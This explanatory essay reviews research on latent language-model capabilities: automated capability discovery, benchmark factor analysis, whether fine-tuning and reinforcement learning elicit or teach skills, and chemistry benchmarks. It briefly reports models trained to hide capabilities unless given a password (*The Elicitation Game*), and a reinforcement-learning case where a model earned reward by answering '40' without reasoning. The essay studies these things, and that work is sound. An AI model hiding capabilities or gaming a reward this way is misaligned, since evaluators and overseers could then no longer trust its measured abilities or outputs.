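*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that people can give a language model any input, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone tries them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. In their own experiment, Ganguli and colleagues found that language models could act as simple recommendation systems with very little relevant training data. The paper also suggests that developers and users may be unaware of most of a model's capabilities. The examples make this plausible, but nobody had measured the proportion.

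Researchers are trying to replace chance discoveries with automated searches. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model invent tasks for another. The first model wrote each task as a short program with instructions and a marking rule, adjusted the difficulty to the other model's performance and discarded ideas too similar to earlier ones. When OpenAI's GPT-4o filled both roles for 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty check, in 25 groups. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when told to reverse a sentence, capitalise its words and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

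About 20 percent of proposals still passed the novelty check at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed the tasks for GPT-4o instead, the search found 2,873 in 46 groups. The number of discoveries therefore depends heavily on which model proposes the tasks. The 1,330 tasks also include failures, so that number is not a count of abilities.

Volunteers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks from the first search to be clear and valid, and their marks mostly agreed with the automatic ones. But the automatic marking was slightly too generous, and agreement fell on the hardest tasks, where a surprising ability would be most interesting. One answer that Lu and colleagues present as a success looks doubtful. The puzzle describes a solid whose front view seems to be 7 units tall and whose side view is 5. GPT-4o answered that the solid is a pyramid 3 units high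 with a total height of 5, which fits neither view.

### What common factors can predict

A more systematic way to predict untested abilities is to look for patterns in existing scores. Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI ranked models on each of its benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as for those from the same field (0.79).

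Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that three components accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The share explained by the first component or factor alone depends on the sample. It was 90 percent for 19 models and five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which also cites an earlier figure of 66 percent from 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent.

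Studies don't agree on the number of factors either. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three with another that found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to tests that cover too few kinds of ability. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models and found evidence for a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Some non-random error remained under every structure they tried. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that principal component analysis assumes the wording and answer format of individual benchmarks don't distort the scores, but the earlier examples show that they often do.

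Even a strong general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, so a model with high scores should also do well on untested tasks. In the contingent case, skills are separate and improve together only because developers work on all of them at once, so a skill that no developer had worked on could be weak even in the best model.

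In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component explained about half the variation. A smaller second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from several OpenAI models. The Claude models were relatively good at operating a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view because it matches Anthropic's known priorities. A better test would use an unusual task that was absent from training, but outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

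Comparing old and new models together also inflates the correlations, because newer models are better at almost everything, just as older children have both larger vocabularies and longer legs. A general factor can therefore help predict that a new model will probably beat an old one at retrosynthesis, but it is much less useful for judging whether either is good at it.

### Counting abilities

Whether a model has "many latent abilities" depends on what counts as one ability. Predicting amide formation for ten thousand acids and ten thousand amines could count as one ability or as 100 million. The factor studies suggest one or a few dimensions, while automated discovery produced 1,330 or 2,873 tasks for the same model. These numbers measure different things. Factors describe how models differ from one another, so a skill that all models had to the same degree would not appear as a factor.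 Automated discovery counts the tasks that another model happened to classify as new and interesting.

The share of capabilities that are latent is easier to define. Chemists could fix a list of 500 reaction types before testing, with several unfamiliar molecules for each, and compare a standard test with the best elicitation available. If a model handled 200 types on the standard test and another 100 only with better elicitation, 20 percent of the list would have been latent. That figure would apply only to this list and these two ways of testing. The comparison would also have to allow the same number of attempts in both conditions, or correct for guessing, and exclude tools that supply the answers.

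## Whether further training reveals a capability or creates it

Some of the most effective ways to bring out a capability change the model's weights. If a chemistry score rises from 10 to 60 percent after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have brought out a skill the model learned in pretraining, or it may have taught the skill. The usual test is how much training the improvement took. A hundred short examples can't contain much chemistry, so if they are enough to produce a difficult skill, the model probably had most of that skill already.

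In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the capabilities out without it. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best. Putting examples in the prompt or writing the start of the answer for the model worked reasonably well, but steering the activations did not. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal a skill that is known to be present. However, these models were trained to hide something they could already do, and fine-tuning may work differently on a skill that pretraining only partly developed.

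### When a little training proves little

The argument fails if the skill is simple enough to learn from a few examples. If the answer to every question on a test were "amide", any model would soon score 100 percent, but that wouldn't show that it already knew the chemistry. Other cases are harder to classify. In 2023, GPT-4 could often decode ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 but almost never with a shift of 2. A few worked examples might have closed that gap, and whether they would have revealed a skill or taught one is partly a matter of definition.

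The need for heavy training doesn't prove that a skill was absent, either. The training method may be inefficient, or it may damage what the model already had. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning made their orbit network lose information about speed and distance.

The number of examples is also a crude measure, since one example may be a single letter and another a page of explanation. A better measure would be how much information the model takes from the examples.

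### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They imagine two people with identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only one of them has the answers, and she sends them one at a time to the other person, using the model's current predictions as a code. The less the model expects an answer, the more bits it takes to send. After each answer, both people train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical and the next answer may take fewer bits.

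The total cost of sending the answers includes some unpredictability that no amount of training would remove. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the same number of new answers would cost under the finished model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

EDL stands for excess description length. Here ℓᵢ is the loss on answer i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of answers, and L is the finished model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. EDL estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model took from the training answers. Memorised answers add nothing on average, because they don't help with new questions. If all the answers were random, the expected EDL would be zero however long the training lasted.

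An invented example shows how the measure separates a skill that training unlocks from one it teaches. Each question shows a molecule with four numbered atoms and asks for "the site". This could mean the most acidic atom, the most crowded one, the one easiest to oxidise or the one an acetyl group would attach to. Suppose the tester always means the last, and each meaning always points to a different atom.

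One model can already identify all four kinds of site but has no information about which kind the tester wants. It gives each atom a probability of 1/4, so the first answer takes 2 bits to encode. That answer rules out the other three kinds, and each later answer takes 0.1 bits. After 100 questions, the total is 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits gives an EDL of 1.9 bits.

Another model can't identify any of these sites. It also begins by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and makes no progress for the first 40 questions. The next 40 answers take 1 bit each as it learns part of the chemistry, and the last 20 take 0.1 bits each. The total is 80 + 40 + 2 = 122 bits, which gives an EDL of 112 bits. The two models match in both their starting scores and their final scores, but this one absorbed almost 60 times as much information.

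Changing the size of the training set also produces a different pattern for each model:

| Training questions | EDL per question, skill already present | EDL per question, skill taught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 bits | 0 bits |
| 40 | 0.05 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 80 | 0.02 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 100 | 0.02 bits | 1.1 bits |

In real training, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows if the skill is latent. If training has to teach the skill, they expect that EDL per example may rise first, because the early examples don't yet let the model generalise. For instance, a model might need at least one example of each of 50 reaction types. If the examples arrive in random order and every type is equally common, covering all 50 would take about 225 examples on average.

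Their paper previews experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, in which both patterns appeared. The most convincing experiment changed a model's prior knowledge directly. Teaching it multiplication in one notation beforehand reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. *Bits That Count* extends the method to reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a skill to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

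*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. A hundred 32-bit numbers can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of uncompressed text. They probably couldn't contain a complicated skill, so the rest of the network must have supplied most of it. But the gap is only the improvement that full fine-tuning achieves. If full fine-tuning barely improves a chemistry score, we learn little about the model's chemistry ability from closing 95 percent of the gap.

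### What a low bit count leaves open

A low EDL is consistent with recall as well as reasoning. A model that had memorised every reaction in a test might need only a couple of bits to identify which question the tester was asking. Donoway and colleagues say the measure does not reveal whether better predictions come from understanding, pattern matching or memorisation. EDL can help show that a skill was latent, but not that the skill is more than shallow.

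Rare skills barely affect EDL, just as they barely affect the average loss in pretraining. Someone who calculated a single EDL for all of chemistry could miss that the model had to learn a rare reaction from scratch. If competence is patchy, it would be better to calculate EDL separately for each type of reaction.

Learning an answer format can also distort the early measurements, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. EDL also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which must stay the same in any comparison. So far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot settle the larger dispute about reinforcement learning, which provides much of leading models' training in reasoning.

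### Reinforcement learning as an amplifier

In the version most relevant to reasoning, a model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each final answer. To decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt, a common method called GRPO compares it with the average for its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If all the attempts at a problem fail, their rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.08 percent.

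*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirms that this matters in practice. In models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, problems of medium difficulty produced the largest gains, and problems that the base model had failed eight times in a row produced the smallest. Training on a single very hard problem sometimes made a model worse. In one case, the model earned the reward on a geometry question by writing only "40", without any reasoning, a kind of shortcut that training then reinforces.

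All this suggests that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a base model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues made an influential case for this view in 2025. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, summarise the main result as base models catching up with their trained counterparts in pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, when k is large. If the base model could already solve the same problems, training has made it more reliable but hasn't enabled it to solve new ones.

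*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests that the result may arise because training raises the success rate on some problems while lowering it on others. Suppose a base model solves one test problem in 50 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 100 and 0 percent. The average score on a single attempt rises from 26 to 50 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

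Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at individual problems. They took a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and found 29 school-level problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then let the base model try each one 64 times:

| Attempts by the base model | Share of the 29 problems solved |
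|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

The base model could therefore already solve all 29 problems. But the first row shows that ordinary sampling succeeded almost a quarter of the time, so the problems were not very hard for it. Du and colleagues had classed a problem as unsolved if the model failed when it always chose the most likely token. With only 29 problems, the result is also compatible with up to about 10 percent of such gains being new abilities. It is even weaker evidence about problems that a base model fails thousands of times.

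Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain from reinforcement learning came from formatting. Brief training raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, while the share that were correct regardless of format changed much less. They got almost the same effect without training by shifting the base model's activations along a few directions that reinforcement learning had strengthened. Most of these directions corresponded to layout, such as breaks between steps and marks around mathematical expressions.

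Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the improvement depends on a small number of tokens. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They had the base model write the answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at about 4 percent of positions and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 percent of the gain.

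The effect of the opening word is good evidence of elicitation, because "Alright" contains no mathematics. The effect of the later replacements is harder to interpret. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so replacing 4 percent means the trained model made roughly 250 choices, each based on all the preceding text. Those choices could have added ability, just as a grandmaster could transform a weak player's games by choosing one move in 25. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own first choices at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent, which suggests that the trained model's choices contained something the base model didn't reliably have.

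### Evidence that practice can extend a model's reach

Longer training may produce more than the short runs do. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. They describe this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning. They also cite a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues that concluded prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

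*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* makes the most explicit case for new capabilities, arguing that training can make a model more accurate at simple steps until it can complete long chains of them. If a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will solve the whole problem in 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24 percent of attempts. Raising the accuracy of each step to 70 percent increases this to 0.7⁵ ≈ 17 percent. The same calculation would apply to a synthesis plan.

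*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests the argument with four invented algebraic systems, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The researchers trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The paper reports that some problems went from practically unsolvable to reliably solvable. Accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on their steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96.

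Whether these count as new capabilities depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. The paper treats a problem as out of reach if the model fails it 128 times in a row. A model with a 0.24 percent chance per attempt would have about a 27 percent chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts, but a 91 percent chance within 1,000. The two sides can therefore agree on the probabilities and still disagree about whether the base model had the capability. Either way, the practical difference is large for a chemist, who would have to test each proposal in the laboratory.

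The paper also finds that reinforcement learning can make a model worse at some problems, including single steps, while improving its average reward. A finished model may therefore have lost abilities that its base model had. This is a reason to test both versions where developers release them.

### Four regimes between revealing and creating

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the distinction depends on whether training changes the model's "accessible support", meaning what it can practically produce within a limited number of attempts. It does not depend on whether the training method is supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because either can strengthen existing behaviour, and either can introduce new behaviour if the examples or attempts come from outside the model's usual range.

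Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The best possible result under this rule is:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Here p(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, R(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. This amplification alone can produce a large gain on one problem and almost none on another, depending on how often the base model is already right. If it is right 1 percent of the time, its success rate rises to 60 percent. If it is right once in a million attempts, the rate rises to only 0.015 percent.

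Li and Liu divide the range between elicitation and creation into four regimes. The chemistry cases in the table are illustrations:

| Regime | Starting point | What further training needs | Possible case in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | the model already does it reliably | examples that stabilise it | giving a known product in the required format |
| Tail reweighting | the model does it rarely, but repeated attempts find it | a reward that picks out the successes | naming a product correctly once in 50 attempts |
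| Barrier-crossing discovery | the model seldom gets through the necessary intermediate steps | search, rewards for partial progress or tools | planning a long route with several unusual intermediates |
| Unsupported | the model practically never does it | new information or a different model | using a reaction type absent from training |

The 29 problems that Du and colleagues studied are consistent with tail reweighting. The invented algebra problems are closer to barrier-crossing discovery, although the models needed only practice on single operations, without search or tools. Breaking a task into steps that a program can check may also be a way to cross the barrier.

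The scheme is mainly useful for deciding what evidence to look for, such as the base model's success rate over many attempts. Li and Liu report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the regimes depend on the number of attempts and the sampling method. A language model gives almost every string some probability above zero, so there is no sharp point at which a behaviour becomes impossible.

### MiST and the prerequisites for chemistry

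In *MiST*, Bran, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied these conditions in chemistry. They use the term latent solvability for the requirement that a base model already gives correct answers a non-negligible probability. Without this, reinforcement learning has no successes to reward. They propose two prerequisites in chemistry. The model needs symbolic competence, which is the ability to read and write notations such as SMILES, and enough latent chemical knowledge to produce correct answers occasionally.

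To measure symbolic competence, they took 10,000 molecules from the public database PubChem and made damaged copies of their SMILES strings by deleting grammar characters, such as brackets, with a probability of 20 percent. They then compared how well the model predicted the intact and the damaged strings:

symbolic competence score = difference between the two averages / pooled standard deviation

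A score of 0 means the model does not distinguish the two groups. If the values followed a normal distribution, a score of 2 would mean that the average intact string is more plausible under the model than about 98 percent of the damaged ones. The test needs no chemistry questions or written answers, so it can detect familiarity with the notation even in a base model that doesn't follow instructions.

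Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored only 0.96 and 0.97. Neither could turn a systematic chemical name into SMILES or get more than 0.2 percent of reaction products right. Bran and colleagues continued pretraining the models on about 2.9 billion tokens, mostly from chemistry papers and filtered web pages, with SMILES strings inserted wherever the text named a molecule. They then used supervised fine-tuning on about 1 billion tokens, including worked answers from DeepSeek-R1. These two stages make up mid-stage scientific training (MiST). After MiST, they ran reinforcement learning separately for each task.

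For the 7-billion-parameter model, the percentages of correct answers changed as follows:

| Task | Base model | After added text | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of reaction, with written reasoning | 12.1 | 14.7 | 30.1 | 63.9 |
| Predicting the product, with written reasoning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 29.8 |
| Turning a name into SMILES, direct answer | 0.0 | 0.2 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
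| Proposing an inorganic material, direct answer | 40.8 | 45.6 | 38.2 | 67.4 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements from 10.9 to 63.9 percent on naming reactions and from 40.6 to 67.4 percent on inorganic materials, but these figures compare the 3-billion-parameter base model with the trained 7-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's own gains were slightly smaller, from 12.1 to 63.9 percent on reaction naming and from 40.8 to 67.4 percent on materials. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 10.9 to 46.8 percent on reaction naming and from 40.6 to 64.9 percent on materials.

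Bran and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on reaction prediction without the two earlier stages. The 7-billion-parameter model still got no products right, while the model trained through all the stages got 29.8 percent right. Latent solvability predicts this failure, because without the earlier stages the model almost never produced a correct answer, which left reinforcement learning almost nothing to reinforce.

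How much each training stage helped depended on the task. The added text raised the larger model's symbolic competence score from 0.97 to 1.67 but hardly improved its answers. Supervised fine-tuning then raised name translation from almost 0 to 65.7 percent, which is best described as teaching, since the fine-tuning data contained many examples of exactly that task. Reinforcement learning added nothing there, but it more than doubled the score on reaction naming. The model already named reactions correctly 30 percent of the time, so tail reweighting would be enough to explain that gain without a new skill.

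It is less clear that reaction naming needed all the earlier training. The base model already named 12.1 percent of reactions correctly, so reinforcement learning might have had correct answers to reinforce from the start. The reported test without the earlier stages covered only reaction prediction, where the model began near zero.

Bran and colleagues conclude that a model needs a symbolic competence score above 1.5 before reinforcement learning can unlock chemical reasoning. The score correlated with later results, at 0.64 for reaction prediction and 0.60 for name translation. But these figures come from variants of only two base models, and many of the variants differed in their chemistry training as well as their scores. A score below 1.5 is therefore better treated as a useful warning that reinforcement learning may fail than as proof that it will. The researchers also found the score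 less informative for inorganic materials, where the notation is harder to damage in a meaningful way.

### Whether a trillion-parameter model meets the prerequisites

MiST is evidence against assuming that any language model has strong chemistry skills that the right reward would bring out. These two models had practically no ability to predict reactions, and producing that ability took billions of tokens of further training. But the models were at least 140 times smaller than K2 and had learned from different text.

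Size alone doesn't settle the matter. Bran and colleagues measured the symbolic competence of several larger base models as well:

| Base model | Parameters | Symbolic competence score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 1.48 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 2.10 |
| Mistral | 24 billion | 2.32 |

The smallest and largest Qwen models in the table scored almost the same, while a Mistral model a third the size of the largest Qwen scored more than twice as high. The training text seems to matter more than the number of parameters. This fits the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which the share of exam questions in the data strongly affected which skills a model acquired.

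A trillion-parameter model could easily have seen enough chemistry. The 2.9 billion tokens that Bran and colleagues added equal only about 0.02 percent of K2's pretraining text. If K2's developers included that much material with SMILES strings next to molecule names, pretraining alone could have given K2 the prerequisites for many chemistry tasks, which the small Qwen models lacked. Moonshot hasn't published a breakdown of the pretraining data detailed enough to check, but outsiders could measure the symbolic competence score on the released base model.

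A high score would still show only that K2 can handle the notation. After training on the added text, the two small models could distinguish intact from damaged strings fairly well, but they correctly predicted less than 1 percent of reaction products. A more telling test would measure how often the K2 base model finds the right product over many attempts with unfamiliar molecules, compared with guessing among the plausible sites. If it succeeded once in 50 attempts, later gains from reinforcement learning could mostly be elicitation. If it failed thousands of times on a type of reaction that it handled well after training, the training probably taught it something.

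## Chemistry evidence from molecules and single reactions

Early claims that language models outperform chemists were based on exam questions. Tasks that require a model to work on a molecule's structure are better evidence of whether it can handle compounds it has never seen.

### Exam questions

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChemBench, a set of 2,788 questions, about 91 percent of them multiple-choice. The team took some questions from university exams and question banks, wrote others and generated the rest from chemical databases. Nineteen volunteers with training in chemistry answered a subset of 236 questions and could search the web for some of them. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best volunteer.

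The comparison favours the models in some ways. Of the 16 volunteers who described their background, 13 were doctoral students. The questions also covered most of chemistry, while chemists usually specialise. On a sample from a German certification exam on chemical regulations, GPT-4 answered 71 percent correctly and the volunteers 3 percent, a gap that mostly reflects familiarity with the regulations.

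The models did worse when the answer depended on a molecule's structure. One group of questions asked how many signals a compound would produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which chemists use to identify compounds. The answer depends on the molecule's symmetry. For example, acetone's six hydrogen atoms occupy equivalent positions, so they produce one signal. o1-preview answered 22 percent of these questions correctly. Comparing this score directly with the volunteers' would be unfair, because they saw drawings while the models saw SMILES strings, but 22 percent is low for a model that did so well overall.

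Mirza and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the complexity of the molecule. A model that worked through each structure should make more mistakes on complicated ones, so the researchers suspect that the models relied on similarity to their training data.

Models do worse on questions with more steps, even when the questions require the same knowledge. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) compared questions from Indian textbooks for the last two years of school with questions from a competitive entrance exam that follows the same syllabus. Across 45 models, accuracy averaged 13 percentage points lower on the entrance exam. OpenAI's o1 dropped from 85 to 76 percent on the multiple-choice questions. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may have closed this gap.

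### Tasks that require reading a structure

*Crucible* (2026) describes two other benchmarks, ChemIQ and ChemCoTBench, as moving from recall to reasoning. Runcie, Deane and Imrie used a program to create ChemIQ's 816 questions (*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, 2025). Models must write short answers instead of choosing from a list. Some questions ask for the number of bonds on the shortest path between two atoms, and others ask for the product of a common reaction or the structure that fits a set of simulated NMR data. A model is unlikely to have memorised the distance between two randomly chosen atoms, so success on that task is better evidence against recall than a high exam score.

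Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered 50 to 57 percent of the questions correctly at their highest reasoning settings, while models without extended reasoning answered 3 to 7 percent correctly. On shortest-path questions, o3-mini was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for GPT-4o. On a harder task, the models had to match up the atoms in two SMILES strings for the same molecule. o3-mini succeeded on 52 percent of these questions and GPT-4o on none.

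o3-mini and GPT-4o had different training, so the gap between them doesn't show what GPT-4o could do under better conditions. Runcie and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend on reasoning. More reasoning improved its score until the three highest settings, where progress nearly stopped. A test at the lowest setting would therefore have missed ability that was already in the weights.

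But reasoning doesn't always help. According to *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B counted atoms correctly 85.5 percent of the time without its reasoning mode and 80.5 percent with it, a difference within the margin of error. On the same task, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 42.5 percent, and a version with extra training in reasoning scored 71.5 percent.

o3-mini's accuracy at matching atoms fell as the molecules got larger. This is the pattern that Mirza and colleagues had expected from a model that works through structures and had not found in the older models. It fits genuine step-by-step work, although a longer string also gives a model more opportunities to make copying errors.

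### Correct answers and faulty steps

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, tested newer models on ChemCoTBench-V2, an updated benchmark with 5,620 questions. Eight models had to edit molecules, predict reactions and write their intermediate steps in a fixed format. These are the percentages of correct final answers for four of them:

| | Adding a group to a molecule | Replacing a group | Predicting a product | Retrosynthesis |
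|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 91.7 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7 | 80.3 | 42.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 92.3 | 85.3 | 33.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.3 | 60.3 | 24.0 | 8.0 |

The models were much better at making a change specified in the question than at predicting which change would happen. The retrosynthesis scores may also leave out some workable answers.

Guo and colleagues then checked the intermediate steps with software. When the models had to decide whether two SMILES strings described the same molecule, they were right 86.9 percent of the time on average, but all of the checked steps matched the answer key in only 29.9 percent of cases. In another example, Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the correct product but named a reaction type that didn't match the key. Many correct answers apparently did not depend on the reasoning the models wrote down.

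The check is strict, though, because one wrong step fails the whole answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the reference steps after seeing the correct result. A step that differs from the reference can sometimes be valid chemistry, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a model reasoned badly.

One of the reported drops is hard to interpret. When a molecule had to improve in two ways, the models achieved each goal about 71 percent of the time but both together less than 10 percent. If both figures applied the same standard to the same molecules, at least 42 percent would have to meet both goals, so the joint score presumably uses a stricter standard.

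The required format also led to better answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised equivalent SMILES strings 63.7 percent of the time when it answered directly and 86.3 percent when it filled in the steps. Its success rate at improving a single physical property of a molecule rose from 36.1 to 76.7 percent. The format suggested a method but supplied no facts about the molecule, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. The format didn't help with every task, and the model's ring counts became slightly less accurate.

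### One molecule in several notations

If a model represents the molecule itself, its answers should not depend on how the molecule is written. Runcie and colleagues found that accuracy on shortest-path questions was substantially lower with randomly ordered SMILES strings than with standard ones. This suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns in the text. But a random order can also place bonded atoms further apart in the string, which would make the question harder even for a model that had not memorized the standard string.

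Saadi and Wang found in their drug experiment that names and structures give models access to different knowledge. Models also translate unreliably between the two. *ChemInsight* (2026) reports that models converted common names into systematic chemical names with 44.5 to 78.8 percent accuracy, and into SMILES with only 29.4 to 56.6 percent. A chemist who asks about a compound by name may therefore get an answer based on the wrong structure.

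Consistent answers can also come from recall. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) examined whether leading models reproduce published property values digit for digit. Rewriting each molecule's SMILES string did not eliminate this recall, so testers can't assume that reordering the strings prevents memorised answers. Turning off the models' reasoning reduced the recall, but they produced the values again when it was turned back on. Extra thinking time can therefore bring out memorised facts as well as problem-solving ability.

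### Predicting the products of patent reactions

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test of forward reaction prediction. The test used 5,000 reactions held out from USPTO-50k, a standard collection of about 50,000 reactions from US patents. Each model received the starting materials in SMILES and had one attempt to write the main product. Without any training on the task by the researchers, Claude Opus 5 got 78.7 percent right, GPT-6 Astra 63.0 percent and Kimi K3 57.4 percent. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B got 1.2 percent.

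The researchers scored answers by exact match after software converted the model's answer and the recorded product to a standard SMILES form. This conversion would make the two valid strings for aspirin identical, so a model isn't penalized for starting from a different atom. An answer with the right bonds but the wrong three-dimensional arrangement counted as wrong, as did an invalid string or a missing answer.

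Aneesh and colleagues also scored the answers under more forgiving rules that ignored salts, three-dimensional arrangement and the exact positions of some mobile hydrogen atoms. Opus 5's score rose to 82.9 percent, GPT-6 Astra's to 65.3 and Kimi K3's to 60.6. Strict scoring therefore explains only a small part of the errors, though under either set of rules, a real product that the patent didn't record would still be marked wrong.

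These scores can't show how well the models handle new chemistry. The patents and the dataset have been public for years, so any of the large models may have been trained on some of the reactions. The models also ran at different settings, with Kimi K3 limited to low reasoning effort. More reasoning or repeated attempts might have raised its score.

### Reactions with a missing reagent

The overall ranking hides a large difference between types of reaction:

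| Percentage correct | Test reactions | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an acyl group | 1,107 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Forming a carbon–carbon bond | 536 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 81.9 |
| Forming a ring that contains other elements besides carbon | 103 | 69.9 | 75.7 | 44.7 |
| Removing a protecting group | 824 | 81.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Reduction | 457 | 41.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
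| Oxidation | 55 | 38.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

A protecting group is a temporary attachment that stops part of a molecule from reacting. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than Opus 5 on the three reaction types at the top of the table, but it failed almost completely on reductions and oxidations, which are basic chemistry.

The reason is that this version of USPTO-50k leaves out solvents, catalysts and conditions, and often the substance that drives the reaction. In 1,439 of the 5,000 test questions, the prompt contained one starting material and a statement that there were no reagents. These included all 55 oxidations, 450 of the 457 reductions and 702 of the 824 removals of protecting groups.

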